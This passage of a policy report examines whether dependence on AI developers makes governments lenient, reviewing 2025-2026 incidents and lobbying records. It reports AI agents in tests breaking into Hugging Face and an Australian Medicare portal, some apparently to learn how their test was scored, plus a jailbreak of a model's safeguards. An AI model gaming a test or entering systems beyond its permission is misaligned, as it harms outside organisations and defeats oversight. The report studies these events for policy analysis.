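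A second experiment covered 129 moments when a researcher had made a wrong choice. Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's best model, proposed a better next step in 64 percent of them. When the researcher had already chosen well, models did better only about 20 percent of the time. On CORE-Bench, an outside benchmark, models try to reproduce published results from the original code and data. Their success rate rose from about a fifth in 2024 to nearly 100 percent fifteen months later, but reproducing a study doesn't require deciding which study to run. People also still intervene often in the work of OpenAI's research agents. For now, losing AI would slow these companies a great deal but not stop them.

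### Whether a pause costs more when research is faster

A developer that doubles its pace of research loses as much progress in an eight-week pause as it used to make in sixteen weeks. It can cite this larger loss to officials, who may fear that a foreign rival will take advantage of the pause. METR's findings are evidence that each week now matters more, but nobody has shown that officials have treated a developer more leniently because of it.

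The lead a developer loses in a pause depends on its rival's speed, not its own. Suppose the leading developer gains two points a week on some measure of capability, its rival gains one, and the lead is twelve points. A six-week pause cuts the lead to six points, and the leader needs another six weeks to restore it. If the rival also gains two points a week, the same pause eliminates the lead, and the leader doesn't regain it because both then advance at the same rate. The argument against imposing a pause as a sanction is therefore strongest when rivals have also automated their research and aren't subject to the sanction. Anthropic similarly warns that whoever continues while others pause could take the lead.

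Some developers voluntarily halted training or held back deployments in 2026 after incidents. These pauses show that a developer can stop some work and survive, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it would accept an order to stop. A company that pauses by choice decides what to stop, when and for how long, so it can pick the work it will miss least. A regulator might instead halt the training run the company values most and keep it halted until inspectors are satisfied. A training pause can also leave researchers and their agents free to design the next run, so the research that relies most on AI can continue. To judge how much a pause set a developer back, outsiders would need to know which work stopped, what continued and how far the next model fell behind schedule.

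Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers did so too and everyone could verify it. It thinks one company could pause immediately, but that this would be much less useful because it would mainly change who is in front. Agreeing to pause alongside competitors is different from accepting a penalty that applies to one company. An imposed halt would also have been especially damaging in November 2026, when Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest initial public offering in history.

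### What officials don't know about unreleased models

A developer that keeps its best models for internal use knows more about them than the officials who might restrain it. Mehta notes that internal systems tend to be the most capable versions and are among the least regulated, because most rules apply when a product reaches the market. Barnett warns that a government that can't see inside companies might not learn of a catastrophically dangerous model until after its release.

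METR read both the public and private versions of the risk report Anthropic published in August 2026. It concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

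Anthropic's safety policy contains another threshold, for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In a filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks it already has. Officials relying on the company's judgment would therefore learn of the change later than if they relied on hers.

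Anthropic can reply that it invited METR in. It also plans to give evaluators from several organizations the kind of access its own risk teams have, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defended the heavy redactions in METR's public report by arguing that details of the speed-up could help other developers go faster. That concern is a reasonable one about publication, but it doesn't justify withholding the details from a regulator that can keep them confidential. The access is also voluntary, so Anthropic could withdraw it if relations turned hostile, as they might after an incident.

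It is less clear that ignorance makes officials lenient. They may miss a danger and do nothing, or suspect the worst and suspend more than they need to. The evidence establishes that the gap in knowledge exists, but not that it improves a developer's bargaining position.

### Employees who could refuse

AI developers have depended on a small number of people with rare skills. If those people refuse to work on a model they consider dangerous, or take their concerns to the government, managers have to listen. A company whose AI agents can do the same work has less to fear from a walkout. It could keep operating during a dispute with a regulator even if its own staff sided with the regulator.

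No public evidence shows that relying on AI has reduced researchers' influence over AI developers. Anthropic describes a narrowing human role, in which people direct and review work that Claude carries out. But if fewer people direct the work, each of them could have more influence. If one researcher supervises work that used to occupy ten, that researcher's resignation interrupts as much work as ten resignations would have before, at least until someone else takes over.

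Employees also still speak up. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a statement from about 1,337 employees of AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The signatories include chief scientists and founders, so the statement is weak evidence that employees will oppose management. Signing a statement also demands much less of employees than refusing to work, which would be a better test of whether they can still restrain their companies.

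### Regulators who need the models they inspect

Inspectors may need AI to inspect a heavily automated company. Mint reports that in August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Each week, a monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 records of their activity for further automated review, and about 50 reached a person. If each flagged record took ten minutes to read, an agency would need more than 400 full-time staff to read them all. An agency without that many staff would need a model to read them. The best model might belong to the company under inspection, in which case suspending the company could disable the agency's tool.

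As a small example, Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze data. Nothing suggests that this softened METR's conclusions, several of which were unwelcome to the company. There is also no public evidence that a government has dropped a sanction to keep access to a model it used for inspections.

A regulator can also avoid the problem by using a rival's model, which may be more impartial anyway, or by running an open-weight model on its own computers. If it expected to suspend every developer at once, it could keep an approved copy of a leading model for official use, as the Pentagon did with Claude on its classified networks.

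A regulator has no substitute for access to the model it is inspecting. Mehta observes that outside evaluators, including government institutes, often get less access than a company's own testers, and proposes weighting their hours by level of access. An hour with full access to a model's internals would count as one hour, and an hour through the ordinary customer connection would count as 0.2. Mehta offers these weights only as placeholders. A legal right of access would address evaluators' limited access more directly than a second supplier would.

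### Why automated research weakens limits on training

Automated research could also weaken a sanction after officials impose it. Barnett's proposed ban on large training runs works only while dangerous models need large, visible clusters of chips to train. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, by a factor of 3 to 60 a year according to estimates Barnett cites. At the slowest rate, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four.

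A ban that lasted more than a few months would therefore need limits on research too. Barnett considers these difficult but possible while people do the research, because relatively few people can advance the frontier and a government could track and interview them. Interviews would reveal little if AI systems did the research. Models still running under a training ban could keep finding ways to train their successors on fewer chips. Officials would then have to monitor the use of existing models too, including by ordinary users, whom a training ban would otherwise leave alone.

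Existing models may not be good enough for this yet. METR understands that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", according to ETV Bharat. Experiments also need chips. Anthropic expects that if AI ran the whole research process, the supply of computing power would largely set the pace. A government that controlled large clusters would then have some control over research as well. How much control it had would depend on how much could be learned from small experiments. The agents in Anthropic's supervision project used about $18,000 of computing, too little to fall under a rule aimed at giant training runs, but their result did not transfer cleanly to the models such a rule would cover.

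## What governments did after AI incidents in 2025 and 2026

Limits on AI training or research are effective only if a government is willing to impose them. Governments had to decide whether to do so after several incidents in 2025 and 2026. In June 2026, the United States forced a developer to withdraw its two newest models. After most of the other incidents, officials opened inquiries, negotiated a voluntary agreement or kept buying AI systems.

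| Episode | Harm | Who depended on the developer | Sanctions available | Action and timing | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Offensive public posts | Users of X, little federal work | Withholding contracts | Pentagon award of up to $200 million six days later | None that addressed the posts |
| Grok's sexualized images, from December 2025 | Abuse of real people's photographs, including children's | Users of X | Blocks, large British and EU fines, loss of contracts | Blocks and investigations within weeks, while the Pentagon adopted Grok | Protecting women and children (blocks), military usefulness (Pentagon) |
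| Bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, June 2026 | None publicly known | Customers who had used it for three days, cyber defenders | Export licensing, with criminal and civil penalties | Order three days after release, lifted 18 days later | Possible use by foreign military intelligence |
| OpenAI agents' entry into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Break-in at another company | Businesses, federal agencies, the Pentagon | Investigations, lawsuits | Senate inquiry about two months later | Oversight |
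| OpenAI agents' entry into an Australian Medicare portal, 2026 | Unauthorized access to a public service | Australian businesses and agencies | Investigation | Hearing | No known reference to dependence |
| Breaches in tests of Anthropic, Meta and Google models, 2026 | Entry into outside organizations' systems | Businesses and agencies | Investigations, lawsuits | Industry-wide inquiries and a voluntary accord | Reluctance to slow AI |

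### Grok and its government customers

On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and made other antisemitic remarks. xAI deleted posts and apologized. On July 14, the Pentagon gave xAI one of its four awards to AI developers. Such awards take months to arrange, so officials had probably chosen xAI before the posts. They could still have postponed its award, which would have left the armed forces with three other suppliers.

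Dependence can hardly explain the award, because the Pentagon had little work running on Grok. Political favor isn't an obvious explanation either. Musk had been Trump's largest campaign donor, but the two had publicly fallen out a month earlier.

WIRED reported in August 2025 that the General Services Administration (GSA), a civilian agency, had been about to offer Grok to federal agencies and dropped it, apparently because of the posts. Two weeks later WIRED reported that the White House had told GSA to put Grok back, and in September GSA announced a price of 42 cents per organization. Agencies could already get rival chatbots for a dollar or less, so leaving Grok out would have cost them almost nothing, and no official is known to have said that the government needed it.

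The second scandal, which did more direct harm, began in late December 2025, when users of X had Grok turn photographs of real women, and sometimes children, into sexualized images. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January and restored access within about three weeks, after the company promised safeguards. Blocking Grok risked little for either country, since people could use another chatbot in the meantime. Britain's media regulator opened a formal investigation that can lead to a fine of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue, and the European Commission opened one that can lead to a fine of up to 6 percent. The European Union also passed a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, which applies from December 2, 2026.

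On January 12, the day the British investigation opened, Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would add Grok to its networks. He said he wanted models without ideological limits on lawful military use, which he also demanded in the dispute with Anthropic. When the Pentagon removed Claude a few weeks later, it had more reason to keep Grok. The Pentagon's dependence on Grok may have protected xAI from then on, but Hegseth had already adopted Grok by that point.

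### The order that stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both are versions of one model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to the public, with safeguards that block most cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only selected partners in Project Glasswing received it. In that program, companies and agencies use the model to repair their own systems. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

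At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Because it could not sort its users by nationality, it switched off the models for everyone that evening.

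**Legal basis.** Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, privately and without advance notice, that it now needs a license to export something. According to Just Security, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions that Lutnick cited. One covers exports to military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, although the order applied to foreigners from all countries. The other lets the government set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power.

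The order's legality is doubtful. Export rules cover the release of a technology, and a person who types a question into Fable 5 sees only the answer, never the weights or the source code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it stated that potential access alone does not count as releasing a technology. The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by collecting a huge number of its answers, as Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing. But under the same rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code is not an export, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

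Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic and called the legal authority plausible. He also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, presumably because existing law did not clearly cover it. On June 23, the company Legion Legaltech sued to challenge the order.

Despite these doubts, Anthropic complied within hours and stopped running the models. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties," and the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. A government can therefore stop a service before any court has decided whether the government has the power to do so.

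In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic believed the immediate cause of the order was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found one for Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took part in the company's contacts with officials before the order, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it.

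The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, by then out of government, wrote that it could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code to exploit a flaw, but all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small, cheap Haiku 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

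The order may have had another cause. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* quotes Senator Mark Warner as saying that the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) told him Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems during an authorized test. Warner said this on June 11, the day before Lutnick's letter. No agency has confirmed it. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials also worried about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern would fit Lutnick's letter better than the jailbreak does.

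**Effect on users.** Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but they had been able to use it for only three days. Most could return to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous leading model. The change was harder for businesses whose software automatically adopts the newest model, because some had come to rely on Fable 5 without deciding to. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, warned that even moving to Opus 4.8 might require rechecking customer contracts, data rules and test results.

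Parts of the NSA had also lost access to Mythos 5 by June 23. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) linked this to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, so the export order may not have been the cause.

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day, and Lutnick called the company regularly. On June 26 he let more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies, use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees. He withdrew the rest of the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

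Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block the technique Amazon had found. Anthropic says the classifier blocks it in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints from some users that the model had become worse. Anthropic also promised the government early access to important new models, some of its computing power for official research, and prompt warnings of serious jailbreaks. Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* that Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

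### Why the government relented after 18 days

Lutnick's explanation was that Anthropic had dealt with the risks. The new classifier makes this credible for the jailbreak. It is less convincing for the danger named in his first letter, because foreign users got Fable 5 back on July 1 and Anthropic still could not reliably tell which of them worked for a foreign army. If officials mainly feared that such users would get hacking tools from the model, better safeguards would address much of that concern. Anthropic reports that the government's AI testing center examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong, but if the old ones were already that good, it is harder to see why the order was necessary.

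In return for lifting the order, the government also got written commitments from Anthropic and a threat to enforce them. Four weeks earlier, it had no law that required the company to submit new models for testing, and on June 2 Trump had signed an executive order that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Some of the commitments continued work Anthropic was already doing, and *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists help with standards for future models among the terms. On this reading, the suspension ended quickly because it had worked as a bargaining tool. The lawsuit gave officials another reason to settle before a judge could rule on their powers.

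Dependence is another possible explanation, but the evidence for it is indirect. American institutions got Mythos 5 back first, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that such models can help people defend computer systems. Officials may have wanted their own agencies and large companies to regain the model as soon as possible. They may equally have started with the users they trusted most, as a government worried only about misuse would.

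Officials mentioned the country's position in AI, but none is known to have given customers' losses as a reason for lifting the order. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Lutnick as saying that the work on Fable 5 would "strengthen America's leadership in AI." A department spokesman had said much the same on June 26. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American industry, but this was his inference.

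Outsiders made that argument more forcefully. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, told Axios that the order undermined the government's program to sell American AI abroad (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Investors complained that it gave Chinese rivals time to catch up (IBTimes UK, *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*), and China was getting closer to a competitor to Mythos (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Allied governments resented depending on decisions in Washington. If these complaints moved Lutnick, Anthropic benefited more from officials' concern for the industry than from its customers' need for Fable 5.

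The settlement and the new safeguard are probably enough to explain the reversal, though concern about American leadership may have sped it up. The model had been available only briefly, so customers had built little on it. That explains the start of the episode better than its end.

The government soon intervened even earlier, before a model's wide release. OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, then released it widely in July. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers." Delaying a release interrupts nobody's work because people don't yet depend on the new model, so such dependence cannot deter officials from imposing a delay.

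### Agents that entered other organizations' systems

In July 2026, AI agents did damage outside the company that built them. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, which published its investigation in August, counted about 1,200 agents in the test and found that roughly 700 joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible.

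Other developers then reported failures. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered the systems of three real organizations during badly configured tests, some as early as April, and it reported a fourth incident in September. Models from Meta and Google also breached outside systems during tests, as did OpenAI's agents, which entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. LawAI, a legal research institute, held an event in Washington on August 24 about such containment failures and noted that even Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had announced one.

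No government ordered any of these developers to withdraw a model over the breaches, and there seems to be no public record of a resulting fine or cancelled contract. Anthropic lost its Pentagon work in 2026 over the terms of use, not an incident. American officials suspended a model in June over a jailbreak with no known victim, but a month later they left OpenAI's models running after its agents had broken into another company.

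Greater dependence on OpenAI could explain the difference, but so could several other things, most obviously the law. The June order rested on rules about foreign access to technology. The Hugging Face agents were working for an American developer in its own tests, so a ban on foreign customers would not have affected them. Prosecutors generally have to show intent in a hacking case, which is hard when a company's agents did something it never asked for. Officials also had no license to revoke, because American developers don't need one to train a model or test it internally. OpenAI had already paused some of its own training, which left officials less to order.

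Mackenzie Arnold, who directs LawAI's work on American policy, said at the August event that voluntary reports from AI companies had "proven insufficient." He called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate, more insight into models that developers use internally, and government preparation for the next serious incident. His list fairly describes what American officials lacked in July.

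### Inquiries, state laws and European powers

In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach about two months earlier. A congressional inquiry can embarrass a company's managers and force the company to produce documents, but it cannot impose a fine or suspend a model.

An official confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so that incident can't have prompted it. FTC investigations often take years, so the absence of a penalty by the autumn is very little evidence of whether officials feared the consequences of imposing one.

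State laws were also poorly suited to these incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Its definition of a loss of control covers cases that cause death or injury, so a break-in that hurts nobody may fall outside it. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for OpenAI, which earned that much about every 22 minutes at its March 2026 revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which requires faster reports, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

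European officials have stronger powers, but these took effect only on August 2, 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request information from a developer, evaluate its model, fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, and in serious cases have the model restricted or withdrawn. The Commission's requests for information are the first step in that procedure and could lead to severe measures or to none. It is also uncertain how far the Act applies to a model that a developer is testing in another country and has not yet sold in Europe.

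Australia had a more direct interest than most countries because the agents had entered one of its public services, and it responded with a hearing. Restricting OpenAI's sales there would have hurt Australian users without changing how the company runs its tests.

### The White House accord

The main American response to the breaches was a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. Five days later he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force."

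The accord does not look like a penalty, because its terms were the same for OpenAI, whose agents had attacked another company, and for Nvidia, which mainly sells chips. Dependence on individual developers also does not seem to have decided how officials treated them. If it had, the developers whose customers could most easily switch should have faced harsher terms, but Meta and xAI, which had far fewer business customers than OpenAI or Anthropic, got the same agreement.

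If officials were protecting the industry as a whole, one would expect equal terms. Trump said days before the signing that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes," and on the day he promised never to "stifle" AI. He was more openly reluctant to restrain AI than Lutnick had been in June. But Trump had opposed AI regulation long before these incidents, and he did not claim that hospitals, banks or the armed forces could not work if a developer had to stop. He may have feared losing growth or falling behind China, or simply disliked regulation.

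An auditor could still make later sanctions easier if officials can see its findings. Otherwise the government would again be relying on the developers' own reports, which is what Arnold objected to.

### Separating dependence from other explanations

The ratings below are judgments based on what officials said, the powers they had and the harm that became public.

| Episode | Did officials cite dependence? | Slow procedure | Missing legal powers | Low realized harm |
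|---|---|---|---|---|
| Award to xAI, July 2025 | No | Likely, award already under way | No | Possible |
| Pentagon's adoption of Grok, January 2026 | No, but Hegseth cited military usefulness | No | No | No |
| Lifting of the June 2026 order | Only as national leadership in AI | No | Possible, with a lawsuit pending | Likely |
| Response to Hugging Face breach | No | Likely | Likely | Possible |
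| Response to Medicare portal breach | Not in public, as far as is known | Likely | Likely | Unclear |
| Response to other test breaches | Only as reluctance to slow AI | Likely | Likely | Possible |

The Pentagon's two decisions on Grok are the clearest cases of leniency. Officials could have refused xAI's product and had several suppliers to choose from, and the second scandal had caused serious harm. They bought it anyway, though they hardly depended on it at the time. They must have had a motive other than dependence, and that motive could also explain leniency in cases where dependence seems the natural explanation.

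Political relations might be such a motive. Anthropic had quarreled with the administration, and it received both of the severe sanctions of 2026. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to apply export controls to other models with comparable hacking capabilities, and that Hegseth celebrated the June order. If officials used the order partly to punish Anthropic, it is weaker evidence that they would suspend a developer they liked. However, OpenAI was on better terms with the White House and still had to accept restrictions on GPT-5.6, which counts against a purely political explanation.

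Six episodes, two involving the same chatbot, are enough to rule out a few claims but too few to measure how much dependence matters. The June order shows that a government can still stop a leading model from a major developer. It's not known whether a government could stop a model that customers had relied on for a year, or several developers' models at once, because none has tried.

The comparison between June and July is less useful because the developer, the law, the type of incident and the company's relations with the White House all changed along with dependence. Researchers also see only the incidents that developers disclosed or victims noticed.

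Europe may provide a better test. The Commission can now fine a developer or have its model withdrawn, so it can no longer blame a lack of authority if it fails to act after a new incident. Comparing how it treats similar breaches by developers that Europe relies on to very different degrees would give much better evidence about dependence than anything that happened in 2025 or 2026.

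## Lobbying records and opinion surveys as tests of rival explanations

Officials may be lenient with AI developers because they fear interrupting services people depend on, but they may also be responding to lobbyists and donors, worrying about China, or unable to get a law through Congress. If dependence explains the leniency, it should be greatest where users can't switch, and those users should oppose sanctions. If the cause is lobbying and donations, industries that hardly anyone needs should be able to buy the same treatment.

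### Lobbying in Washington

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each spent more on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 than in any earlier quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the government watchdog POGO, puts their total at about $7.5 million, nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) adds up the companies' own filings and gets $5.79 million. It attributes the difference to accounting methods.

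Older technology companies still spend more. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter. But the newer developers are catching up. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its to $2.22 million, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years.

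According to Lindblom's theory of structural power, officials give way before any company asks. If developers could count on this, they would have little reason to expand their lobbying so quickly, so the increase suggests that they don't think structural power is enough. This inference is fairly weak. At its March 2026 revenue, OpenAI earned its whole third-quarter lobbying budget of $1.53 million in little more than half an hour, so lobbying would be worthwhile even if it rarely worked. Officials may also not know how much a sanction would hurt until a lobbyist tells them, in which case lobbying helps structural power work.

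Spending is a poor measure of influence. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a declared expense doesn't show that any decision changed, and that a filing can list a bill without revealing whether the company supports it. Companies also tend to spend more when they expect to lose. The record quarter began in July, the month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

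The cryptocurrency industry is a useful comparison because few hospitals, banks or armies depend on it to operate. Truthout's *The Tech Oligarchs Have Captured Washington*, an advocacy article, calls the industry the largest political spender of the 2026 election cycle, at over $200 million. In April 2025 the Trump administration closed the Justice Department's crypto enforcement team. An industry can therefore get lenient enforcement even when few essential institutions depend on it, although the administration may have been friendly to crypto for reasons other than money. But the Clarity Act, the bill the industry most wanted, failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 50 in September 2026.

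### What AI money achieved in the midterms

AI companies' investors and executives put far more money into elections than the companies put into lobbying. Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates, campaigned specifically on AI policy. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Public First wants stricter rules, and its funders include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

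NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent over $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million. The two networks' totals contradict Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation." Counting technology donors' other gifts would strengthen his case. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, alone put more than $445 million into the election, according to NDTV Profit, far more than the two networks combined. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts contributions from Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz at $116 million, mainly to Republicans, though some of that may have gone through Leading the Future and not all of it concerned AI.

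Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates won, with two races still uncalled, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats. If each of the 48 had an 85 percent chance of winning without help, about 41 would have won anyway. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

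The most expensive contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York involving Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost even though the group supporting him spent nearly twice as much. The result may still have frightened other lawmakers out of writing similar bills, but there is no way to count how many bills it prevented.

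Leading the Future won that race but lost a planned $25 million donation in the process, which Brockman withdrew after OpenAI employees protested. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores as saying the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI." It also describes a watchdog's complaint that Leading the Future broke disclosure rules by routing more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, so the published records may not show where all the money went.

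Some of the candidates Leading the Future helped did not adopt its views. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed. It also spent more than $4 million on the South Carolina Senate race, which the Republican Darline Graham lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points.

By then AI had become a salient issue, the kind on which Culpepper argues business tends to lose. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice. The networks retreated from close races, which suggests that they saw their support as a liability there. The Democrats' victory is much weaker evidence, since voters had many other reasons to turn against the party in power.

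### Fights over state laws

The industry's main goal in Congress has been preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws, but Congress has not passed one. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considers "onerous". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the administration's moves over the following year was a statute.

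The leading bill in the House is now the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July 2026. Its first version would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19 its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, proposed replacing this ban with a federal minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive.

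The results in the states were mixed:

- In Connecticut, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, asked the governor to veto a broad AI law. He signed it anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).
- In Colorado, xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's AI Act. Before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law that relies mainly on notices to the public.
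- In Utah, a Republican's bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that its author, Doug Fiefia, went on to beat a sitting state senator with 69.5 percent of the primary vote. He plans to bring the bill back, Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, writes.

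The industry did better where the federal government was on its side. Dependence doesn't naturally explain this, because requiring a company to publish a safety plan or report an incident doesn't cut off service to any hospital or bank. If officials mainly feared interruptions, they should have minded these rules least. CCIA does make an economic case, estimating that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that would come from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. It concerns growth the country might miss and gives officials little information about what users would lose today.

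Weak federal regulation may also reflect how hard it is to pass any bill. A bill must pass both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and then needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Democratic majority in the Senate at 56 to 44. An opponent of regulation therefore needs to keep only 41 senators, and could do this with modest sums and without structural power. The same difficulty hurts the industry when it wants Congress to override state regulation.

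### The argument from competition with China

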